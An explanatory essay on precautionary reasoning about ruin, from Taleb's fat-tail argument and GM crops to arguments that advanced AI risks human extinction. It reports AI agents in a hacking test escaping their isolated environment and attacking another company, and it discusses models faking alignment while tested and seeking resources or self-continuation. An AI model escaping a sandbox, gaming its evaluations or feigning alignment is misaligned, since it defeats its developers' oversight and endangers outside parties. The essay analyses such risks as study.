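Taleb and colleagues argue that connections between the parts of a system produce fat tails. Independent shocks largely cancel out, but when one shock can trigger others, the damage grows. Banks came to depend more on one another in the late 20th century, and the stable figures from the 1980s onwards misled people who relied on them, until the crash of 2008. In nature, oceans, mountains and other barriers usually contain a local failure. Global trade and travel weaken these barriers, so they think the principle matters more now than in the past.

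They also claim that more uncertainty calls for more caution. Suppose ruin lies 10 units below the expected outcome. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the chance of falling that far is about 1 in 10^23. Raising the standard deviation to 1.5 increases the chance to about 1 in 77 billion, which is an enormous relative change but still a tiny risk. Suppose instead that the tail is fat, and that the chance of a loss greater than x is (s/x)², where s measures the spread. Raising s from 1 to 1.5 then increases the chance of ruin from 1% to 2.25%. Doubt about a model therefore matters much more in practice when the tails are fat.

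Four of the five authors applied this reasoning to global warming in *Climate models and precautionary measures* (Norman, Read and colleagues, 2015). They argue that even without reliable climate models, the right policy would be to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, because harm rises faster than the dose of carbon dioxide and there is only one planet. On this view, a person who distrusts the models should want stronger action.

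This conclusion holds if doubt widens the range of outcomes around the same central estimate, and if that estimate is on the safe side of the barrier. A sceptic who thinks the models exaggerate warming has a lower central estimate, which can reduce the chance of ruin. If the central estimate is ruinous, a wider range around it also reduces that chance, because a safe outcome becomes more likely.

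Taleb and colleagues also favour barriers that keep failures local. They prefer removing a source of danger to adding a remedy, because a remedy in a complex system can create new dangers. But people can disagree about what counts as removal. For Read, reducing emissions qualifies because it means tampering less with the climate. The climate scientist Judith Curry took the same preference as an argument against new restrictions on energy. She also used the paper's framework to argue that climate change is not a ruin problem, because its harms are regional, some regions gain, and the regional harms do not add up to ruin. The framework alone cannot settle this dispute, which depends on facts about the climate.

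### Crops and reactors

Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to genetically modified (GM) crops but not to nuclear power on a small scale. A reactor accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied such accidents extensively, and the damage is far smaller than global. Governments can therefore weigh the costs and benefits of a few reactors. For nuclear power in large quantities, the authors would invoke the principle. (Taleb disclosed that a nuclear industry association had paid him for lecturing on risk in 2011.)

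GM crops, by contrast, reproduce and can crossbreed with wild plants, so nobody can be sure of recalling them. Farmers also adopted them quickly, and by 2014 they made up almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States. The paper argues that a harmful variety from traditional breeding tends to die out locally before it can spread, whereas an engineered one can reach a large share of the world's fields before anyone notices a problem. It rejects the reply that GM crops could relieve hunger, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

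Critics disputed the biology. The University of Georgia's Parrott Lab, which works on crops, described the feared scenario as one in which a gene makes one variety so attractive that farmers plant it everywhere, and a disease then destroys it. The lab objected that no plant species grows everywhere and that adapting a crop to a new region takes many more genes than any documented gene transfer has moved. Few if any strains of plant disease occur worldwide either. A conventionally bred plant could in theory cause the same disaster, so any such danger would not be specific to genetic modification.

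These objections make the monoculture scenario very unlikely but do not rule out harm by a route nobody has thought of. Other critics argued that harm can spread without causing ruin. The blog post *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) compares GM crops with invasive species, which can devastate an ecosystem but still allow it to settle into a new balance. The risk writer David Ropeik, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, noted that none of the studies the paper cites points to anything like the end of life on Earth. The Genetic Literacy Project generally supports biotechnology, but Ropeik is right on this point because studies of toxins in food, even if sound, concern illness and not extinction.

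Another objection is that the category is too broad. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) argues that "GMO" does not name a meaningful class of organisms. On the project page for *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues specify that they mean transgenic crops, which carry genes transferred from other organisms, and argue that these pose a distinct class of risk. The narrower term still covers plants with very different genes and different chances of spreading.

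*Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* responds to critics of the original paper. It accepts that a critic could refute the argument by showing that the tails are thin or that harm can't become systemic. It rejects scientific consensus as proof of safety, since experts once agreed that trans fats were harmless. The original paper also dismissed demands for biological expertise as the "carpenter fallacy", on the grounds that calculating the odds at roulette doesn't require a carpenter.

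A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog replied that someone who wants to know whether a particular roulette wheel is fair does need to know how it was built. Probability theory can show what follows once a crop is in the fourth quadrant, but biologists and ecologists have to judge whether it belongs there. Taleb and colleagues have established that GM crops spread, but not that they could cause ruin.

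The paper nevertheless had some influence. In 2015, the Supreme Court of the Philippines invoked the precautionary principle against GM crops. Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*, describe the decision as the first of its kind in the world and connect it to the paper. The court set its ruling aside the following year because the field trials in dispute had already ended.

### Is the cost of ruin infinite?

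Taleb and colleagues defend their rule with two arguments. The first, the accumulation argument, is that a person who keeps taking small "one-off" risks of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability one. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. This reasoning may not apply to a risk that people take only once.

The infinite-cost argument does not depend on a risk being repeated. It defines harm as the total destruction over the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so its cost counts as infinite, and multiplying that cost by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected cost. The argument also assumes that benefits are finite, so no benefit could justify any chance of ruin. If the argument succeeded, it would establish the zero-tolerance version of the principle.

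One problem with its measure of harm is that the same method makes any benefit that lasts forever infinite too. A commenter on Gelman's blog likewise doubted that the benefits of GM crops must be finite if the harms can be infinite.

Extinction also has an infinite cost only if humanity would otherwise have had an infinite future. Suppose that unrelated dangers give humanity a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction every year. Humanity would then last another 10,000 years on average, so extinction today would take away an average of 10,000 years of human life on Earth, a vast but finite loss. The accumulation argument, which says that a persistent risk always ends in ruin, therefore conflicts with the claim of infinite cost, because a species that faces such a risk has no infinite future to lose. The cost could be infinite only if the yearly risk fell fast enough for humanity to have a real chance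 of surviving forever.

Taleb and colleagues give another reason for treating ruin as infinitely bad. Destroying everything, they argue, is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of everything, because it also destroys the future. That is plausible, and it justifies treating extinction as very bad. But losing all of humanity could be a million times as bad as losing a tenth of it and still be finitely bad.

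Even if the loss is infinite, the rule fails to guide a choice when every option carries some risk. Suppose a government must choose between a policy with a 10% chance of causing extinction and one with a 1 in a billion chance. Both have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses gives no reason to prefer the second. The government also has no risk-free option, since asteroids, pandemics and wars remain possible whatever it does.

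A defender could repair the rule by telling the government to choose the policy with the lowest chance of extinction and to consider other consequences only in a tie. This gives the right answer in the example, but exact ties almost never occur. If two policies differed in their chance of causing extinction by 1 in 10^30, the government would have to choose the safer one even if it led to a billion deaths. Nobody can estimate chances that finely, so the government's most important decisions would rest on guesses about tiny differences.

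The paper does not apply its infinite-cost argument consistently. It describes a rise in the chance of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30 as "not quite worrisome", treats some natural risks as having "practically" zero probability, and calls for near-certainty of safety rather than complete certainty. If ruin had infinite cost, these judgments would make no sense, because a chance of 10^−40 would have the same infinite expected cost as a chance of one half. They do make sense under a limit on the probability of ruin, though the paper never says where that limit lies.

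The science blogger who criticised the paper's biology made a similar distinction. He favoured "essentially" zero tolerance for extinction risks in general, but would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth in an experiment that could deliver cheap, clean fusion power. With 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. Counting future generations would raise the figure, but it would stay finite for any finite number of people.

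### Tiny probabilities

The infinite-cost argument resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that the chance of eternal bliss makes it worth believing in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out the familiar flaw that many religions promise eternal rewards and punishments, so there are infinite stakes on several sides. The same problem arises with technology. A GM crop might start an ecological collapse, but a ban on GM crops might prevent the discovery that would have stopped one. If both possibilities have infinite stakes, however improbable they are, the argument supports neither policy.

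Taleb and colleagues deny that their principle is related to Pascal's wager. They could argue that a spreading organism has a known way of reaching everyone, whereas Pascal had no comparable evidence about God. That is a good reason to consider the organism the more probable threat. But if the harm is infinite, the expected harm is also infinite at any probability above zero.

Finite stakes cause similar trouble. In a 2009 dialogue called *Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed stranger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks the chance of repayment is tiny, so the stranger raises the offer until its expected value exceeds that of the wallet. Pascal, who decides by expected value, hands the wallet over. A mugger could use threats in the same way.

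Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the general view that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, some prize is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain good. The equivalent view for losses is that a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe is worse than any given certain loss. Anyone who goes by expected value and puts no upper limit on how bad an outcome can be must accept this view about losses. The version of the principle that treats ruin as finitely bad therefore has the same problem if its users can keep raising how bad they consider ruin to be.

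There is a serious argument for fanaticism, although most people find it absurd. Someone could exchange a certain good for a 99% chance of a prize a million times better, which looks like an improvement. If they make 2,300 such exchanges, each cutting the remaining chance by 1% and making the prize a million times better, the chance of winning falls to about 1 in 11 billion. A person who considers every exchange an improvement, and who ranks options consistently, must prefer the final gamble to the certain good.

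Someone who rejects the conclusion has to stop the sequence somewhere. One way is to set a maximum on how good or bad an outcome can be. This defeats the mugger, but near the maximum, a further billion deaths would count for almost nothing. Another is to ignore probabilities below some level, such as 1 in a trillion. Then ten billion separate acts could each carry half that chance of ruin, and people would ignore every one, although the combined chance would be about 0.5%. The accumulation argument is therefore a reason to apply a probability limit to the total risk and not to each act separately.

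### Paralysis and the Loch Ness monster

A common objection to precaution is that everything carries some risk, so a cautious person would never cross a road. Taleb and colleagues reply that people look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to others or threaten humanity. Road deaths across a population are thin-tailed. This answers the objection, because Taleb and colleagues never meant their rule for risks of that kind.

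A ban on all risks of ruin does not help when a society must choose between policies that all carry some chance of ruin. Read insists that people look for a safer third option, such as a different kind of farming in place of both GM crops and heavy pesticide use. This is sensible advice where such an option exists. Where none exists, people have to compare the dangers rather than ban them all, and Read himself writes that they should do what is "on balance" precautious.

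Another objection is that nobody has proved that the Loch Ness monster does not exist, so a precautionary society would have to prepare for it. The paper answers that a monster confined to a lake could not cause global ruin. This is true but does not meet the objection, because a critic can choose an imaginary threat to the whole world instead. Some people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for fear that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

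Read offers a better answer in his essay on climate. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that doubts need grounds, so people can dismiss a groundless threat, such as a Giant Pumpkin's threat of revenge on the world. He accepts that no algorithm separates mad threats from credible ones and leaves the distinction to judgement. This is reasonable for anyone who accepts that some risks are too improbable to matter, but someone who believes in infinite harm can't take this position unless the probability of the Giant Pumpkin is exactly zero.

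### Choosing by the worst case

Sunstein has long argued that strong forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. Regulation creates some risks and removes others, so a rule against creating risks forbids both regulating and not regulating. In his view, people overlook this because they notice some dangers and ignore others, partly from a mistaken belief that nature is benign. He accepts milder forms, and in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) he calls it sensible that a lack of decisive evidence should not prevent regulation, citing the Rio wording as an example.

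Taleb and colleagues reply that their argument relies on nature's track record and does not assume that nature is benevolent. Life has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years, so variations of that sort are probably safe. But observers can exist only on a planet where life has survived, however dangerous its history was, so survival alone is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The reply also does not address Sunstein's point that precautions carry risks too.

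In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) still supports some precaution and proposes separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. For irreversible harm, he suggests that regulators buy an "option" by paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Suppose that draining a wetland would bring in $10 million, and that the intact wetland has a 20% chance of being worth $40 million and is otherwise worth nothing. Draining it now has an expected gain of $2 million. If a $1 million study would reveal the wetland's true value, the regulator could order the study and drain the wetland only if its value was low. That plan has an expected gain of $7 million. Waiting is better here even if the regulator gives ruin no special weight, because it expects to learn something.

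Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) recommends special precautions against the worst case when the harm could be catastrophic, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians delay when a precaution has immediate costs and its benefits lie in the distant future. And some dangers are uncertain in the strict sense, meaning that nobody can assign them probabilities. The first two are reasons to carry out ordinary cost-benefit analysis properly, and only the third departs from it.

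When nobody can assign probabilities, one possible rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It avoids infinite costs, but it can lead to poor choices. Suppose one policy yields 10 units for certain and another yields either 9 or 1,000. Someone following maximin would pick the first, giving up a possible gain of 990 to avoid losing 1. The article *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns that avoiding the worst case can eliminate large benefits, or "miracles", and can also impose high risks and costs or create new uncertain risks.

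The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had already tried to specify when maximin is reasonable. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapted a set of conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

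Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, which excludes the Giant Pumpkin. In the example of 9 or 1,000 units, the second condition fails because anyone would care about gaining another 990, and the third fails because 9 units is nearly as good as 10. A society with a comfortable guaranteed standard of living might meet all the conditions when it considers a technology that offers small improvements but carries a realistic but unmeasurable chance of extinction.

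The restrictions answer many objections to precaution, but they also mean the principle applies in far fewer cases. A society whose people are dying of hunger or disease has good reason to care about gains above its guaranteed minimum. Gardiner's principle also cannot settle a choice in which every option has an unacceptable worst case. And if people have usable probabilities, they need a different reason to focus on the worst outcome. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for that focus, pessimism when probabilities are imprecise and a willingness to give bad outcomes extra weight even when probabilities are precise.

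### The dismal theorem

In 2009, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman revived the idea of infinite costs in a more careful form, with what he called a "dismal theorem" about climate change. He derived an infinite result from a fat-tailed distribution of damage and a standard utility function, whereas Taleb and colleagues assume that ruin has an infinite cost.

A simplified version shows how. In the family of utility functions where γ measures aversion to risk, setting γ to 2 means that halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to that person. Suppose that warming might halve the world's consumption once, twice, three times and so on, with each further halving half as likely as the one before. One halving has a probability of ½ and multiplies the value of a future dollar by 4, so it contributes 2 to the dollar's expected value. Two halvings contribute ¼ ×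 16, or 4, and three contribute 8. The sum is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the last, the sum would be finite.

Taken literally, the result means people today should give up nearly everything to secure a little more consumption in the future. Weitzman did not recommend this. He argued that scientists have too little data on extreme warming to rule out a fat tail, and that economists can't trust the precise policies their models produce if those models leave the tail out. He also showed that the answer becomes finite if consumption can't fall below some minimum.

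William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who developed a leading model of climate costs, replied the same year that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He objected to the second assumption because a society that accepted it would pay almost any price to remove even a tiny chance of losing everything, such as from an asteroid strike. Societies do not behave this way, and few people think they should. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require high warming, severe damage and a failure to respond, but that governments can learn and change course as evidence arrives.

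Nordhaus's objection rules out the infinite result, and it applies equally to Taleb and colleagues, but it doesn't resolve Weitzman's concern about the tail. In the simplified example, a floor at about a thousandth of today's consumption allows ten halvings and gives a sum of about 2,000. A floor at about a millionth allows twenty and gives a sum of about 2 million. Both sums are finite, but they differ by a factor of 1,000 because of an assumption about conditions that no society has experienced and no economist has data on.

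## Who argues that advanced AI is a risk of ruin, and how does the argument run?

Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who expect it to end in ruin have to reason from how AI systems work and what more capable ones could do. Most of their arguments fit the same pattern:

1. Developers could build AI that is able to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
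2. The chance that it would do so is not negligible.
3. The loss would be final.
4. People should refuse, or strictly limit, any option that carries such a chance of a final loss.
5. Therefore, people should refuse to build such AI, or strictly limit it.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about the world, and premise 4 is the "avoid ruin" principle. Under the zero-tolerance version of the principle, the argument works if the chance in premise 2 is anything above zero. Under the probability-limit version, the chance must be above the limit, and under the finite-cost version, it must be large enough to outweigh the benefits. If catastrophe is likely, the argument may not need premise 4, because ordinary expected-value reasoning is already enough to reject most bets that will probably destroy everything.

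The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues for the first two premises in a paper on AI companies, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). He argues that evolution, being imperfect, is unlikely to have produced the highest possible intelligence, and he sees no reason why thinking should require a biological brain. A machine could therefore surpass humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. Its goals could conflict with human welfare, because almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence. Whatever its goal, staying in operation and acquiring resources would usually help to achieve it. The machine could act over the internet or persuade people to act for it, so it would not need a robot body.

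Some evidence comes from existing systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test worked and get around it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The incident shows that AI systems can take serious actions their developers never intended. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, which would require far greater abilities.

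Nielsen (2025) gives a different argument for premise 1 in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whoever or whatever wields it. There may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Working on them now takes considerable expertise and resources, but superintelligence could greatly lower that barrier, including for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin gas in the 1990s. On this account, an AI that always obeyed its users could still lead to ruin, so doubting that machines will rebel isn't enough to reject the premise.

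### When catastrophe is the likely result

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the best-known case that catastrophe is the default outcome of advanced AI. His essay *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. He argues that developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

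Much of Yudkowsky's case depends on the claim that humanity gets only one try at aligning a dangerously capable AI system. Developers normally improve a system by correcting its mistakes, but they can't do this if its first serious mistake kills everyone. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and rely on its good behaviour carrying over when it is stronger. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only once a system is stronger. For example, it might become able to deceive its operators by acting as if it were aligned. A careful developer can't escape the problem by building only weak systems, because Yudkowsky expects about five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first one that can.

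Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out a decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the current course will almost certainly kill everyone. Both the zero-tolerance version of the principle and a strict probability limit would rule out those odds.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main claim, quoted in a Lawfare review, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call that outcome "overwhelmingly more likely" but not certain. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, a warning they consider right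 even though a doctor might produce a miracle cure.

Ordinary expected value also supports the case against building superintelligence now, if its proponents' estimate of the extinction risk is correct. With the present world valued at 1 and extinction at 0, building superintelligence at a 95% chance of extinction breaks even only if the surviving world would be 20 times as good as the present one. At a 99% chance, it would have to be 100 times as good. Some people expect benefits on that scale. But Yudkowsky thinks humanity could solve alignment given a century and unlimited retries, and anyone who expects the odds to improve that much has a strong reason to wait.

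Objections to the "avoid ruin" principle therefore don't affect Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It doesn't rely on infinite costs or tiny probabilities. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* answers a critic who had met conference attendees willing to fund AI safety however small the chance of success. It points out that MIRI had rejected such reasoning years earlier, and that Yudkowsky originated the problem of Pascal's mugging. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety gave figures such as 10%, 50% and even 99% for the chance of extinction within a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is vulnerable on premise 2. Good evidence that the chance of extinction is 5% would defeat it, but not the arguments of people who think 5% is far too high to accept.

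### When a small chance is too much

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "maxipok", the rule that we should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Taken strictly, the rule gives survival absolute priority, but Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb. His reasons rest on how many people could live in the future, so they belong to the version of the argument that treats ruin as a finite loss. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future people on Earth. At that figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives.

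Maxipok is a rule for comparing options, and it doesn't ban any of them. Suppose that without advanced AI humanity has a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, and that AI would reduce this to 2% but add a 6% risk of its own. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 90% to about 92%, so building it would be the better choice under maxipok. To use maxipok as an argument against AI, someone has to show that AI increases the total risk.

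The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and called for attention to AI's present harms. Price replied that wrongly dismissing the risk of extinction would be worse than wrongly taking it seriously, so the burden of proof should fall much more heavily on people who want to set it aside. Emergency doctors, for example, treat many patients for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

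This is a rule about which risks deserve attention, and a person could follow it by investigating AI thoroughly and then deciding to build it. Price goes further, to the probability-limit version, when he asks what level of risk would be acceptable. Airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this as "a very crude upper bound" for AI that could threaten the species. A limit of 1 in 10 million still allows 800 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, which may be why he calls it an upper bound. It is also unclear whether a flight would correspond to one new model, one year of development or the whole transition to superintelligence. The limit would be much stricter if it applied to the whole transition than if it applied to each of a hundred models.

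Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has compared AI companies to people playing Russian roulette with the entire human race. The writer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, the player has about a 17% chance of dying. Most people would refuse to play for almost any amount of money, and expected value alone doesn't always explain such a refusal. If the present world is worth 1 and extinction 0, taking a 17% risk of extinction raises expected value as long as the surviving world would be more than 1.2 times as good. To justify refusing even for a world twice as good, someone must either limit the probability of extinction they will accept or count extinction as a much larger loss than the value of the present world.

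Few people see any benefit in Russian roulette, so the comparison also leaves out the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom has instead compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Yampolskiy doesn't need the "avoid ruin" principle, because he considers doom so likely. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, ranks him first and Yudkowsky second. Both rank above ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette, which carry an 84% chance of death if the player spins the cylinder before each pull.

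Taleb and colleagues' 2014 paper applies its rule to GM crops and large-scale nuclear power, not to AI. Anyone who extends the rule to AI has to show that the harm would have fat tails and could spread through the whole system. There is some reason to think it could spread, because essential institutions that come to depend on the same models may fail at the same time, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* The framework can't establish premise 1, that the damage could amount to ruin, for AI any more than it could for crops.

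### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström, writing in August 2025 when OpenAI was about to release its model GPT-5, compares the driver to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

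He acknowledges three differences between the cases and thinks each gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver does. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model, the stakes are vastly greater, and Altman hasn't asked the people whose lives are at risk. The point about stakes is less clear than he suggests, because the benefits of AI are also vastly greater than five minutes. A bet doesn't become worse merely because the possible gain and loss grow in the same proportion. Häggström must also claim that the loss grows much more than the gain, which is plausible for extinction but depends on how good advanced AI would be.

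He rejects zero tolerance, noting that even crossing a street carries a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He wouldn't object to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilisation were 1 in 10^30. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. He takes that figure seriously but wouldn't prohibit the release on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses leads to the problems of Pascal's wager. He also avoids relying on future generations, since a threat to people alive today seems to him reason enough.

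Häggström argues for a limit on the probability of extinction from AI. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson set his at 2% because he thought AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't name his figure but says it is well below the current risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he thinks their tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a sufficiently capable model could behave well only while developers are testing it.

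Häggström also warns against applying the limit to each release separately. If each of 35 releases carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the end. As with the forager's mushrooms, this result depends on the risks being independent. If the risk came from a single flaw that either all the models had or none did, the total would be much lower.

Häggström's argument about consent doesn't depend on any of the three versions. Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology, there would be no new technology. Without individual vetoes, some people bear a risk they didn't agree to. Häggström concludes that the medical standard doesn't fit and calls instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. A single country's election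 would still leave out most of the people at risk, and no election can include future generations.

Consent could also permit a risk that the principle forbids. If a well-informed majority voted to accept a 5% chance of extinction, Häggström's objection about consent would lose much of its force, but his probability limit might still rule the project out. So far, the public has shown no sign of agreeing to such a risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 48% wanted a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. The poll took place during a week of alarming headlines about AI, which may have affected the answers.

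### What researchers estimate

In September 2026 the research group AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers, conducted in December 2024. The group asked them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

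Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) sets out several weaknesses in these figures. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less in such venues. The people who replied may also differ from those who didn't in how worried they are about AI.

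The wording of questions also makes a large difference. Respondents' combined estimate for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but it was 2098 when they were asked about all occupations becoming fully automatable. Such a gap between similar questions suggests that many respondents have no settled forecast, and they have even less basis for estimating the chance of extinction.

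Language models offer no independent check. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey's extinction question. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect both training data, including published expert surveys, and the developers' alignment choices.

People inside the AI companies have given some of the highest estimates. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, who developed a widely used method of training chatbots on human feedback, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of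 an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Other insiders gave estimates under different assumptions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without specifying a period, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind both spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

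An average of such numbers would mean little. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky objects to trading "p(doom)" figures. He points out that the chance of doom depends on what people do, and that two people with the same number may have completely different models of the danger. The useful figures for the "avoid ruin" principle are the chance of ruin if developers continue and the chance if they stop, but most published estimates give neither.

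Surveys of catastrophic risk do not necessarily measure the risk of ruin. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, who rated 24 risks from AI. For 18 of these, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% under business as usual. But the survey's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The world economy could absorb a loss of $100 billion, and humanity has recovered from many disasters that killed more than a million people.

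### Four ways to survive

Instead of asking how AI could destroy humanity, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive it over the next few thousand years. They describe four ways, and see a difficulty with each:

- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough. But progress has been fast, and large numbers of human-level systems might be dangerous even without superintelligence.
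- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans research that would make AI more powerful. But every country and company has an incentive to continue.
- **Alignment:** Powerful AI systems have goals that lead them to leave humanity alone. But people and AI systems may compete for resources, and people plan to keep AI under their control.
- **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But people and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and small risks accumulate over thousands of years.

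Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail, so the probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The table gives five sets of assumptions from the paper. Each figure for a way of surviving is the chance that it works if the ones above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
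|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist overconfident and put the risk at 5% or more. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens, or the total risk will exceed 5%.

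The calculation shows what an optimist has to believe, but it only weakly supports any particular number. A person with no firm views might give each of the four ways of surviving a 50% chance, which leaves a 6.25% chance that all of them fail. If the paper had listed five ways, the result would be about 3%, and with three it would be 12.5%. Asking how humanity will survive also shifts the burden of proof less than Cappelen and colleagues suggest. Someone confident that AI will never become powerful enough to threaten humanity can put nearly all the probability on a technical plateau, and then has to defend only that claim.

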